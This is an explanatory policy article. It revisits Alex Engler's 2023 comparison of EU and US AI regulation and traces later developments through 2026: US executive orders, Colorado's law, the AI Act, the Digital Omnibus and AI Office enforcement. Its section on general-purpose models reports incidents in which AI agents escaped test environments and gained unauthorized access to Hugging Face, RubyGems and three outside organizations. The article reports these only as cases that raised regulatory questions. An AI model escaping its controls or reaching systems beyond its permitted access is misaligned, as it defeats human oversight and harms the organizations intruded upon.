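# Alex Engler's 2023 comparison of EU and US AI regulation, and what happened next

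## What the 2023 paper compared and what it found

In April 2023 Alex Engler published *The EU and U.S. diverge on AI regulation*, a policy paper comparing how the European Union and the United States were governing artificial intelligence. His main finding was that the two governments held almost the same principles for trustworthy AI and were writing very different rules. Across eight kinds of AI application he saw "far more areas of divergence than convergence". The gap worried him most in two places: AI that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a place at a university, and the algorithms that run online platforms. By "alignment", which he wanted more of, Engler meant making the two sides' rules compatible. (Computer scientists use the same word for the separate problem of making AI systems follow human intentions.)

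Engler was a fellow at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and an associate fellow at the Centre for European Policy Studies in Brussels. He had also worked on the EU's proposed AI law in Berlin and Brussels as a Fulbright-Schuman scholar, according to *Alex C. Engler*, a biography on the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's website. Brookings now lists him as a former fellow on its page *Alex Engler*. Alongside the paper, Brookings disclosed that Google, Amazon and Meta are among its unrestricted donors, and stated that no donation influenced the findings. All three run platforms subject to EU laws in the comparison. Engler nevertheless recommended that the US write rules for online platforms too.

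Engler (2022) had sounded more hopeful fourteen months earlier, in an article titled *The EU and U.S. are starting to align on AI regulation*. He pointed to several moves by American agencies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, had begun a rulemaking that touched on AI discrimination and fraud. The EEOC had announced an initiative on AI in hiring, and five financial regulators had opened an inquiry into banks' use of AI. He wrote that the list was "starting to look a bit like" the EU's list of high-risk uses, and that the US could end up leading in practice because the EU might need years to pass and enforce its law.

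The two pieces contradict each other less than their titles do. Engler already thought consistent rules unlikely in 2022, and he cited a 2009 analysis that documented thousands of regulatory differences and other non-tariff barriers between the two economies, which later negotiations had done little to remove. The pieces differ mostly in what he measured. In 2022 he looked at how much the agencies were doing, and in 2023 at how much legal power they had to do it. Others were reaching a similar view that spring. Brice (2023), in *US, EU approaches to AI converge in principle*, reported officials as saying that the two approaches did not yet converge in practice and that the US might remain limited to voluntary, sector-by-sector measures.

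### The American instruments in April 2023

The US had no general law on AI, and few people expected Congress to pass one. It had several White House documents, a voluntary technical framework, and some agencies applying older laws to AI.

The oldest document was the Trump administration's *Executive Order 13859* (2019), which dealt mainly with research money, data, computing power and training. Its one section on regulation gave the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that reviews agencies' budgets and rules, 180 days to write guidance on regulating AI. Agencies with regulatory powers then had another 180 days to review those powers and submit plans.

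The guidance arrived fifteen months late, in November 2020. In *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications*, Vought (2020) told agencies to avoid actions that "needlessly hamper AI innovation and growth" and to consider new rules only after deciding that federal regulation was necessary. Agencies were to base the extent of their intervention on the degree of risk, and they could choose not to regulate at all. They also had to compare the risks of an AI system with the risks of doing without it. Vought favored light regulation but, in a warning similar to Engler's, wanted agencies to talk with foreign regulators, partly to reduce the risk of "unnecessary regulatory divergences" from major trading partners.

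Vought set 17 May 2021 as the deadline for the agency AI regulatory plans. Each agency had to list the statutes that let it regulate AI, the AI-related information it collected from companies, the regulatory barriers that outsiders had pointed out, and any rules it was considering. Although the administration that ordered the plans wanted little regulation, Engler came to value them as an inventory of regulatory powers.

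Most agencies never published a plan. Engler took his figures from a December 2022 Stanford report. Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023) later described the method in a conference paper, *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*. In October and November 2022, they searched agency websites, the web and the government's AI portal, and found plans from five of 41 agencies. They found none from the Departments of Transportation, Commerce, Homeland Security, or Housing and Urban Development.

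The number of agencies used to calculate the percentage is an estimate, because no public list named those the order covered. The researchers asked a member of the responsible White House committee but got no answer. They counted the cabinet-level departments and agencies, 19 independent regulators and the US Agency for International Development. They could also find only what agencies had made public, although the memo required publication. A somewhat different list would change the percentage, but the result would still be poor.

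The five plans were uneven. The Department of Energy wrote "None" in every section and, in its one-sentence public notice, *M-21-06* (2021), reported that it "has no information" in response. The development agency named no statutory powers and no planned rules. The Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Veterans Affairs provided more. In Engler's judgement, only the Department of Health and Human Services wrote a thorough plan. Lawrence and colleagues counted 11 statutes bearing on AI in that plan (Engler counted 12), along with more than 32 active collections of AI-related information and four planned regulatory actions. A later follow-up, Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates*, found much better compliance with a different duty, which concerned the agencies' own use of AI.

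The Biden administration started afresh instead of pressing for the missing plans. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) set out five principles: AI systems should be safe and effective, avoid discrimination, respect privacy, come with notice and explanation, and leave people a human alternative. Its legal disclaimer describes it as "non-binding" and notes that it "does not constitute U.S. government policy". In January 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a voluntary framework for managing risk at each stage of an AI system's life. Engler thought it was too early to judge how many companies would use it, though industry had widely adopted at least parts of NIST's earlier cybersecurity framework.

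The agencies therefore had to extend their existing powers to AI. The FTC could use its authority over "unfair and deceptive" practices against false claims about AI products and some misuse of data. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau required lenders to explain credit refusals even when an algorithm made them. The Food and Drug Administration had been fitting machine learning into its rules for medical devices since at least 2019. Engler credited this work but concluded that no agency in any sector had the authority to enforce all the principles in the White House documents.

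### The European instruments

The EU was developing separate laws for different digital settings, and some already applied. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits algorithms from making significant decisions about a person's legal rights without human supervision. In 2021, a ruling on that basis required Uber to reinstate six drivers its software had dismissed. The GDPR also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic" of automated decisions, though Engler noted that companies such as home insurers had given only limited answers when customers asked.

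Two newer laws cover online business. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires large platforms to undergo independent audits, explain how they recommend content and give outside researchers access to data. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) bars the largest technology companies, which it calls gatekeepers, from ranking their own products above rivals' products, and lets the European Commission inspect gatekeepers' data and AI systems. Neither is primarily an AI law, but both apply to algorithms because the platforms they regulate depend on them.

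The AI Act was the general law, and in April 2023 it was still a draft. (It entered into force in August 2024.) Engler worked from the Commission's proposal of April 2021, the version that the member states' governments had agreed in December 2022, and what was known of the debate in the European Parliament. The draft sorted listed uses of AI into tiers:

- It would ban a few uses outright, potentially including social scoring, manipulative systems and, with important exceptions, police use of biometric identification in public places.
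- High-risk systems would have to meet standards of data quality, accuracy, robustness and non-discrimination. Their providers would also have to keep records, manage risks and arrange human oversight, and they faced fines of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover.
- Chatbots, deepfakes and some biometric systems would have to disclose themselves to the people who encountered them.

Most of the law's requirements applied to the high-risk tier. This tier covered AI in products the EU already regulated, such as medical devices, lifts and toys, and a list of uses that included hiring, education, financial services, policing and border control. Companies would have to document that these systems conformed to the law and register them in a public database. Harmonised standards, which are technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, would set out the detail.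 A company that meets one is presumed to comply with the law. Those standards did not yet exist, and Engler expected that writing them for so many uses would be a very significant challenge.

### Eight kinds of application

Engler compared EU and US AI regulation in an eight-row table. The last column below shows which EU rules were already law and which were still in draft.

| Application | EU | US | EU rules in April 2023 |
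|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions on jobs, education and credit | GDPR requires a human in the loop; AI Act would add high-risk duties | Patchwork of agency oversight | Part law, part draft |
| Consumer products | AI Act would add AI standards to existing product rules | Separate adaptations by agencies for medical devices, vehicles and consumer goods | Draft |
| Chatbots | AI Act would require disclosure | NA | Draft |
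| Social media recommendation and moderation | DSA transparency and research access | NA | Law |
| E-commerce algorithms | DMA limits on self-preferencing; competition cases | NA | Law |
| Foundation models and generative AI | AI Act drafts considered quality and risk-management duties | NA | Draft |
| Facial recognition | GDPR fines; AI Act would restrict remote identification | NIST tests of accuracy and fairness | Part law, part draft |
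| Targeted advertising | GDPR fines; DSA bans on targeting children and on some profiling | Individual lawsuits and penalties, including against Meta and Twitter | Law |

Half the American entries read "NA". The European column has no gaps, but three of its rows (consumer products, chatbots and foundation models) rest wholly on the unfinished AI Act, and two more rest on it in part. Social media and e-commerce are the only rows where the EU had enacted law and the American entry is empty, and the EU was just beginning to implement those two statutes. Part of the European lead in April 2023 therefore consisted of draft law. Engler made clear that the AI Act was not final, yet in his summary he credited the EU in the present tense with more "comprehensive regulatory coverage", which was somewhat overstated. The rows also differ in importance, since a duty to label a chatbot is minor compared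 with a full set of requirements for hiring software.

Engler expected the least trouble with consumer products. Many American manufacturers already followed the EU's stricter safety rules to sell one product in both markets, and the AI Act would add its requirements to approval procedures those companies knew. He predicted a "Brussels effect" here, the tendency of companies and governments outside the EU to adopt EU rules.

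Engler found "near perfect overlap" between the Blueprint, the NIST framework and the draft AI Act on the principles of accuracy, safety, security, non-discrimination, transparency, explainability and privacy. The EU and US approaches still differed because these principles did not specify which systems they covered, whether anyone had to follow them, or what a regulator could do to those who didn't.

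A program that ranks job applicants might mark down women. The Blueprint said people should be protected from such a program, but it didn't require employers to do anything. NIST offered companies voluntary advice on managing the risk. The EEOC could enforce existing discrimination law against an employer, but could demand only some transparency about the software. The draft AI Act would have required the seller to meet a non-discrimination standard, document the system and register it, and a regulator could have investigated and fined a seller that failed to. American agencies often lacked explicit authority over algorithms, and might have to bring novel lawsuits to find out whether their rules would hold.

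Engler thought the US was ahead in some areas. Some of its agencies had started work on AI before their European counterparts because they weren't waiting for a new law, although he expected the Europeans to catch up once the AI Act gave them powers and money. The federal government was also spending significantly more on AI research, which might produce ways to reduce the risks that worried both sides. The National Science Foundation had funded 19 AI research institutes, and the administration was seeking $2.6 billion over six years for shared research infrastructure. NIST's testing of facial recognition was a more immediate contribution. One analysis compared the accuracy of 189 commercial algorithms across demographic groups, which gave buyers information on fairness but didn't require anyone to act on it.

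### Scope and recommendations

Engler limited the comparison to AI policies with the greatest effect across borders. He left out governments' own use of AI, including in policing and public benefits, because he considered it primarily a domestic matter. He also left out military AI, which member states are responsible for in the EU. He did not cover data protection as a subject in itself, the effect of automation on jobs, or the laws of individual US states and EU countries.

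Because the comparison leaves out the states, "NA" in the American column means only that Engler found no federal policy to report. He knew that California, Connecticut and Vermont had bills on algorithmic harms, and he warned that such laws could lead to disputes over preemption (the displacement of state law by federal law) like those that had held up a national privacy act.

He made four recommendations:

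- The US should complete the agency AI regulatory plans and use them to design a national strategy with compatibility with the EU in mind.
- The EU should allow more flexibility in how the AI Act's requirements apply from one sector to another.
- The US should create a legal framework for online platforms, and until it did, the two sides should jointly document recommendation algorithms and study platforms together.
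- Both should share more knowledge, from technical standards and test results to direct exchanges between regulators, building on the Trade and Technology Council, the forum through which they had cooperated on AI since 2021.

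## Automated decisions about jobs, credit and schooling

Engler saw the most immediate misalignment between the EU and the US in AI used for what he called "socioeconomic decisions", such as who gets a job, a loan or a school place. In his Brookings paper, he attributed this to differences in legal authority. The AI Act would let European regulators apply one set of requirements to every use on its list, from sorting job applications to scoring borrowers. An American agency could act only within its own field, and only where its older statutes applied.

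The FTC, the EEOC and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) each had some useful powers. The EEOC could enforce discrimination law and require a non-AI alternative for people with disabilities, and the CFPB might be able to act against discrimination as well as unexplained refusals. None of these powers resembled the AI Act's standards for data quality or accuracy. Even a useful new American rule might have no European counterpart. For example, the Securities and Exchange Commission might require algorithms that recommend investments to serve the investor's best interest, but the AI Act has no such duty for financial services.

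The EU and US had promised to cooperate on technical standards, which could have narrowed the gap, but Engler wasn't sure this would help much. The EU needed many standards quickly, so European bodies might make the important choices before American regulators got involved. He also suspected that agencies such as the EEOC and the CFPB had little experience working with standards bodies.

### When companies follow EU rules anyway

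An American company that sells hiring software in Europe has to meet EU rules there, and it may find it simplest to meet them everywhere. For Engler, the choice depends on whether following the EU rules worldwide costs more than running separate development processes for different places. Where separate processes cost more, EU rules spread without any foreign government adopting them, which is the commercial side of the Brussels effect.

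Engler thought the effect was very likely for AI inside physical products, where many American manufacturers already followed EU safety rules. He expected trading partners, including the US, to lobby over the EU's standards and eventually adopt them.

Developers already customized many of the models used for socioeconomic decisions to particular countries and languages, so a separate European version would add little cost. Engler found this somewhat reassuring because it reduced the immediate harm of conflicting rules. But it also weakens the Brussels effect, because a vendor that already maintains a European version has little commercial reason to give American job applicants the EU's protections.

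### Two recommendations for reform at home

Engler wanted the US to make its agencies finish their AI regulatory plans, which only five of 41 had published. A full set would show what each agency could regulate and what none of them could. An agency has to know whether it can write rules for hiring software, for example, before it can negotiate rules compatible with another country's. Once the plans were complete, the government could formally review where its approach was likely to conflict with other countries' rules, especially the EU's, and work out what its agencies lacked. Engler thought they might need more staff, subpoena power, and clearer or broader authority to write rules.

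Engler recommended that the EU apply the AI Act more flexibly from sector to sector. A credit model and a program that grades essays can go wrong in different ways, and regulators who could adjust the details would probably write better rules for both. They would also have more room to cooperate with American counterparts in the same field. But national regulators might each adjust the requirements differently and split the EU's own market. Engler therefore suggested a mechanism, possibly involving both national regulators and the Commission, to decide which applications the Act covered and how its requirements applied to them.

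### The American agencies after 2023

President Biden took up part of this agenda in October 2023 with Executive Order 14110, which gave agencies specific tasks rather than asking them again for an inventory of their powers. The Department of Labor had a year to publish guidance for federal contractors on discrimination in AI hiring, and the Department of Education had a year to produce resources on AI in education. The order only encouraged the CFPB and the federal housing finance regulator to consider requiring lenders to check their underwriting models for bias. It could not give agencies new statutory powers, which only Congress can grant. Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *AI deregulation sweeps both sides of the Atlantic* describes the order as the most substantial federal attempt to regulate AI, though one with limited impact.

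President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which required officials to review what agencies had done under the revoked order and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with the new policy. The EEOC removed its guidance on AI in hiring from its website that month. In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents, including one from October 2024 on algorithmic scores in hiring.

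These withdrawals did not change the statutes. Federal law still bans employment discrimination, and lenders still have to give reasons for refusing credit. But in April 2025 Trump told agencies to give low priority to enforcing the law in disparate-impact cases, in which a practice that looks neutral puts a protected group at a disadvantage and nobody has to prove intent. Biased hiring software often does this kind of harm. Applicants can still sue, but they have less help from the government than in 2023.

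Neither Biden's order nor Order 14179 revived the agency plans, so Engler's first recommendation failed early. By 2025 the federal government was moving in the opposite direction.

### Colorado and the preemption dispute

The closest American counterpart to the EU's high-risk rules was a Colorado act that Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024. It imposed duties on both the developers of "high-risk" AI systems and the organizations using them. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* explains that users of certain systems would have had to manage their risks. The act also created a duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Colorado planned to apply the act from February 2026 but later moved the date to 30 June, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*.

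Meanwhile, Republicans in Washington were trying to stop such laws. Their 2025 budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which the Senate removed in July by 99 votes to 1. The administration kept trying to block state laws. CEPA's *US AI Action Plan Prioritizes Innovation* lists the preemption of restrictive state laws among the aims of Trump's action plan. On 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365. According to University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths*, the order relied mainly on the Commerce Secretary to identify "onerous" state laws and on a task force under the Attorney General to challenge them in court. The administration could also withhold federal funds from states whose laws it opposed.

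A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so the administration still needed courts or Congress. On 20 March 2026 the White House published a framework asking Congress to legislate. States would keep their authority over consumer protection and their own purchases of AI, but they could no longer regulate how companies develop models or hold developers liable for misuse by others. The White House also advised against creating a federal AI regulator.

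Colorado's act never took effect. A federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026 (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026), and Polis signed a replacement on 14 May. The state Senate had approved the final version by 34 votes to 1. According to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), the main provision the replacement dropped was the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination.

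The new law applies to automated tools that "materially influence" decisions about education, employment, lending, housing and several other services. In its summary of *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the Colorado General Assembly sets out these duties, which begin on 1 January 2027:

- Developers must describe a tool's intended uses, training data and known limitations to the organizations that use it.
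- Those organizations must notify people when they encounter the tool. After an unfavorable decision, they have 30 days to explain its role in plain language.
- People may correct false personal data and ask for meaningful human review of an unfavorable decision.

The attorney general enforces the law, and until 2030 must give companies 60 days to fix any violation that can be fixed. The law does not give individuals a new right to sue. Most of its protections apply during or after the decision, whereas the AI Act will also require the vendor to show, before selling the tool, that it meets standards of data quality and accuracy.

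It is unclear how much Washington influenced the rewrite. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) credits Order 14365 with getting several states, including Colorado, to narrow or roll back their laws. That probably overstates the order's role in Colorado, where federal pressure was one cause among several. Legislators there had been working on a revision since 2024, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*. The company xAI had also challenged the law in court.

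In 2023, Engler correctly predicted a conflict over preemption, which he compared to the dispute over privacy law. That dispute was about whether federal protections should replace state protections or add to them. By contrast, the moratorium and Order 14365 included no federal rules for hiring or credit software to replace state rules.

### The AI Act's final rules and the late standards

The EU passed the AI Act, and the final version kept hiring, credit scoring and education on the high-risk list. In employment, the list includes software that targets job advertisements, filters applications or evaluates candidates. The Act also kept the draft's main requirements for vendors, including risk management, data quality and human oversight. The maximum fine for violating these requirements is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, compared with the 6% Engler had reported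 from the draft.

Two features make the regime less strict than it may sound. Vendors of hiring, credit and education software assess their own compliance, because biometric systems are the only listed use that can require an outside assessor. A vendor can also avoid the high-risk duties by arguing that its system poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task, but it must document that judgement and register the system. The exemption does not cover software that profiles people, which rules out most programs that rank applicants.

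Engler's worry about standards proved correct. In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to produce the standards by April 2025, and they missed that deadline. The Commission then renewed the request with a later deadline, which was August 2025 according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025) and August 2026 according to a timeline from the Council of the EU. Most of the standards were still unfinished in October 2026, so the bodies missed the new deadline whichever date is right.

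CEN and CENELEC had already tried to speed up the work in October 2025, when they decided that a draft could skip the final formal vote if it passed public consultation, with any comments left for the next version. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this "an exceptional and temporary measure". The first harmonised standard, EN 18286, covers a company's quality management system and took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). A vendor of hiring software can now use it to organize its compliance work, but still has no harmonised standard for measuring accuracy or bias.

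Engler feared that Europe would finish its standards before American regulators could take part. The Americans had more time than he expected, but by 2025 their government had turned against this kind of regulation.

### The Digital Omnibus and flexibility for products

The high-risk rules for listed uses were due to apply on 2 August 2026. Less than a week before, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) came into force and delayed them until 2 December 2027. It also delayed those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

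The Commission had proposed delaying the rules until six or twelve months after it confirmed that standards and other compliance tools were available. Parliament and the Council rejected this and chose fixed dates, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Companies now know when the duties begin, but those duties will begin even if the standards are late again.

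The Omnibus comes closest to Engler's second recommendation in letting some of the Act's requirements vary by sector. Machinery moves to a lighter regime, in which most of the AI Act no longer applies directly. The Commission must instead write equivalent AI requirements into the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. For other products, such as medical devices and toys, the Commission may limit particular AI Act duties where the product's own safety law gives equal or better protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify those cases. Parliament had wanted to move all the product laws to the lighter regime, and Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that disagreement over those laws delayed the deal.

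This mechanism meets one of Engler's conditions, because the Commission makes the adjustments for the whole EU and national regulators can't each make their own. But it covers only products, where he had expected the least trouble between the EU and US. It also depends on an existing safety law with equivalent requirements, and the relevant list includes no safety law for hiring software.

The sectoral flexibility Engler wanted for hiring, credit and education has mostly gone to other sectors. The 2024 Act lets banks meet part of the quality-management duty through the governance rules they already follow, and it allows the Commission to change the list of high-risk uses. The Omnibus adds simpler paperwork for small and medium-sized companies and some slightly larger ones. None of these provisions lets employment or banking regulators adapt the main requirements to their own fields.

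### Repair or deregulation

The EU says it delayed the rules because the standards and the national authorities meant to supervise the Act were late, which made compliance more expensive than expected. European banks welcomed the extra time, as Clancy (2026) reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*.

Critics see a retreat under commercial and American pressure. In a letter cited by Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung, more than 120 civil society groups called the Commission's plans "the biggest rollback of digital rights in EU history". The Carnegie Endowment (2025) was more measured, arguing that the EU's turn toward deregulation might bring gains but put its standing as a regulatory power at risk. That standing also matters for the Brussels effect, because foreign governments have less reason to copy rules the EU keeps postponing.

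The text of the Omnibus mostly supports the practical explanation. The standards were missing, and the main requirements for hiring and credit software remain. Part of the civil society letter was about proposed changes to data protection law, which are not in the Omnibus on AI. Some critics thought the EU had changed too little. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argued that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes were "more cosmetic than real".

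The delay will still have a lasting effect, because the high-risk duties generally don't apply to systems already on the market when the rules begin. If a vendor lawfully sells one copy of a system before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling copies without meeting those duties until it significantly changes the design. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The original Act had a similar exemption, but the later date gives vendors sixteen more months to qualify. Vendors update hiring software often, so many may lose the exemption quickly, depending on what regulators count as a significant change.

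### One hiring tool in December 2026

Suppose a company sells a program that scores job applications, and an employer automatically rejects everyone below a certain score.

In the EU, the GDPR already restricts that last step, because no human supervises it, and lets a rejected applicant ask about the program's logic. The AI Act's requirements on accuracy, data quality and oversight don't apply yet. But the Omnibus already allows the vendor to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. This permission comes about a year before the Act's high-risk rules require the vendor to test for bias.

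Under US federal law, the employer is liable if its use of the program breaks discrimination law. Nobody has to register the program, document it for a regulator or show that it works. Some states add their own rules, such as California's, which apply its anti-discrimination law to AI-assisted employment decisions.

Colorado has repealed its 2024 act and replaced it with a law that takes effect on 1 January 2027. Employers will then have to tell applicants about their hiring software, explain its role to those they reject and offer them human review. xAI's lawsuit could delay the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). If the law starts on time, Colorado's AI-specific duties for hiring software will apply eleven months before the EU's high-risk rules, although the GDPR already gives European applicants some of the same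 rights.

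## General-purpose AI models

A company may build hiring software on a large language model that another company trained. The same model can also draft contracts or write code, and its maker may not know how each customer will use it. These general-purpose models were hard to place in the draft AI Act, which sorted AI systems by use. By April 2023, the member states' governments had proposed requirements for them, and the European Parliament was still debating them. In the paper Brookings published that month, Engler thought it "plausible" that the final Act would regulate general-purpose models, perhaps with quality standards, a duty to pass information to customers, or a risk management system. He saw "no strong evidence" that the US planned anything similar.

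### A cover-letter screener built on someone else's model

To illustrate the problem, Engler described a European developer who fine-tunes an American company's language model (trains it further on selected examples) to analyze job applicants' cover letters. Because the tool is for hiring, it is a high-risk system, and the developer must show that it meets the Act's requirements. But the model stays on the American company's servers, and the developer can only send it text and receive text back.

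Engler thought this could make robustness and explainability much harder to ensure, especially when the supplier works under a different country's rules. The developer can test robustness by submitting the same letter many times with small changes in spelling or layout and checking that the score stays about the same, but it has to repeat the test whenever the supplier updates the model. Explaining a score is harder because the developer can't examine the calculations behind it. The developer can ask the model for reasons, but the answer may not match how the model reached the score.

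Engler warned the EU against "overly broad requirements" that would make suppliers guarantee a model's quality, such as a general standard of accuracy or robustness. A regulator can define accuracy for a model that screens cover letters, but that definition would mean little when the same model writes a poem. He also feared that such rules would needlessly split the market between model suppliers and the companies building on their models.

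Engler treated general-purpose models as a supply-chain problem. He did not discuss catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a weapon or acting outside its developer's control. Most of the rules governments have since written for the largest models address those risks.

### The EU's two tiers

The final AI Act has a separate chapter for general-purpose models, whose duties have applied since 2 August 2025. Providers must document the model, summarize its training data, follow EU copyright law and give detailed information to developers who build on it (Nagrath, 2026, *The EU AI Act’s Costs to American Innovation*).

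Providers of models with "systemic risk" have extra duties. The Act presumes this risk in any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a measure of total computation. Providers must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and tampering. Nagrath cites an estimate that 12 developers have probably crossed the threshold, seven of them American and one European.

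Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign.

The Act's rules for these models fit Engler's advice. Of the three measures he thought possible, the EU requires nearly all providers to share information and providers of the largest models to manage risks. It left out the third, general quality standards, and requires accuracy and robustness only of high-risk systems, whose use is known.

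The cover-letter developer is better off than under the 2023 draft. The American supplier must now describe the model's capabilities and limitations well enough for the developer to meet its own obligations. If the supplier doesn't, the developer can report this to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The office has opened a reporting channel for companies in the developer's position, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Ordinary fine-tuning also doesn't make the developer responsible for the underlying model. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, the developer generally becomes responsible only if its modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

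Documentation doesn't let the developer look inside the model, so individual scores remain difficult to explain. The requirements for hiring software begin in December 2027, and until then it will be hard to judge whether suppliers' documents are good enough.

### The Commission's powers

For the first year the Commission had no formal means of enforcing these duties. It gained them on 2 August 2026. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, sets out how a case can escalate:

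- The AI Office can demand technical documents and other information from a provider.
- If the information is insufficient, or the Act's scientific panel warns of a systemic risk, the office can evaluate the model itself. It can bring in independent experts and request access to the source code.
- If it finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, it can require the provider to fix the problem. In extreme cases it can restrict the model's availability in the EU, or have it withdrawn or recalled.

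A provider can offer commitments during this process. The Commission can make them binding and close the matter, much as it does in competition cases.

The maximum fine is the same as for breaking the high-risk rules, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. For a company the size of Google's parent, Alphabet, Christoph puts the maximum at more than €9 billion. Stan (2026) points out in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the powers cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based, and that refusing a request for information is enough to incur a fine. The Commission imposes these fines itself and doesn't depend on 27 national authorities, which have enforced the GDPR unevenly.

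The AI Office's staffing is a weakness. According to Soares, the office had 145 employees in July, of whom 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Commission has asked for 38 more employees in the 2027 budget.

### The first test of those powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* that the requests went to more than 30 companies and covered safety, security and copyright.

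Two incidents that summer led to a more pointed inquiry. OpenAI disclosed in July that an AI agent running on its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic disclosed that one of its Claude models had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

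On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the answers, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

The companies may have a strong legal defense. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. The Commission reads its powers more broadly. It told Soares (*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026) that the duties on advanced models apply from the start of the main training run until the model is retired. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told her there was no clear consensus. He described the Act as product legislation, built around the moment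 a company puts something on the market.

The Commission's reading suits the purpose of the systemic-risk rules, since a developer can't do much about a model escaping its control if it starts assessing that risk only after release. The wording of the exemption is harder to reconcile with that reading. The exemption doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, but OpenAI and Anthropic can answer that they meant the tests to stay in closed environments. The Commission has already read the rules broadly in another case. According to Soares, it acknowledged that OpenAI had failed to file a report the Act required about an incident in May, when OpenAI's models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software.

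Even if the Commission wins the argument, its strongest sanction, withdrawing a model from the market, would not affect a model that isn't on sale. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company could also say it had shut the model down and moved to another. He wanted regulators to specify preventive measures, such as cutting a model's internet access until its developer has fixed the safety problem.

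Engler expected that American agencies would have to test their authority through novel lawsuits. The EU's powers are much more explicit, but the Commission may need a court ruling too.

### From voluntary commitments to state laws

Engler's assessment of the US was accurate in April 2023 but out of date by the autumn. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, voluntarily committed to the White House to test models before release, partly with outside experts, and to share information about risks, though nobody could penalize them for breaking these commitments.

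President Biden's order of October 2023 made some of this reporting mandatory. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defense. Companies training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, the model's security and the results of safety tests. This requirement ended when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

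State legislatures then took over:

- California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state.
- New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, adds an oversight office and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.
- Illinois's SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026, requires developers to have an independent third party audit their safety practices.

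According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center, no other American jurisdiction requires such audits. The center considers the three laws deliberately coordinated, with shared definitions and core duties. Engler's table excluded state laws, and states went on to pass the main American statutes on these models.

### Federal control under older powers

The Trump administration opposed AI regulation by the states but began to intervene in model releases itself. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement.

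On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology abroad, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. At the government's request, OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is licensing in practice, regardless of the order's wording.

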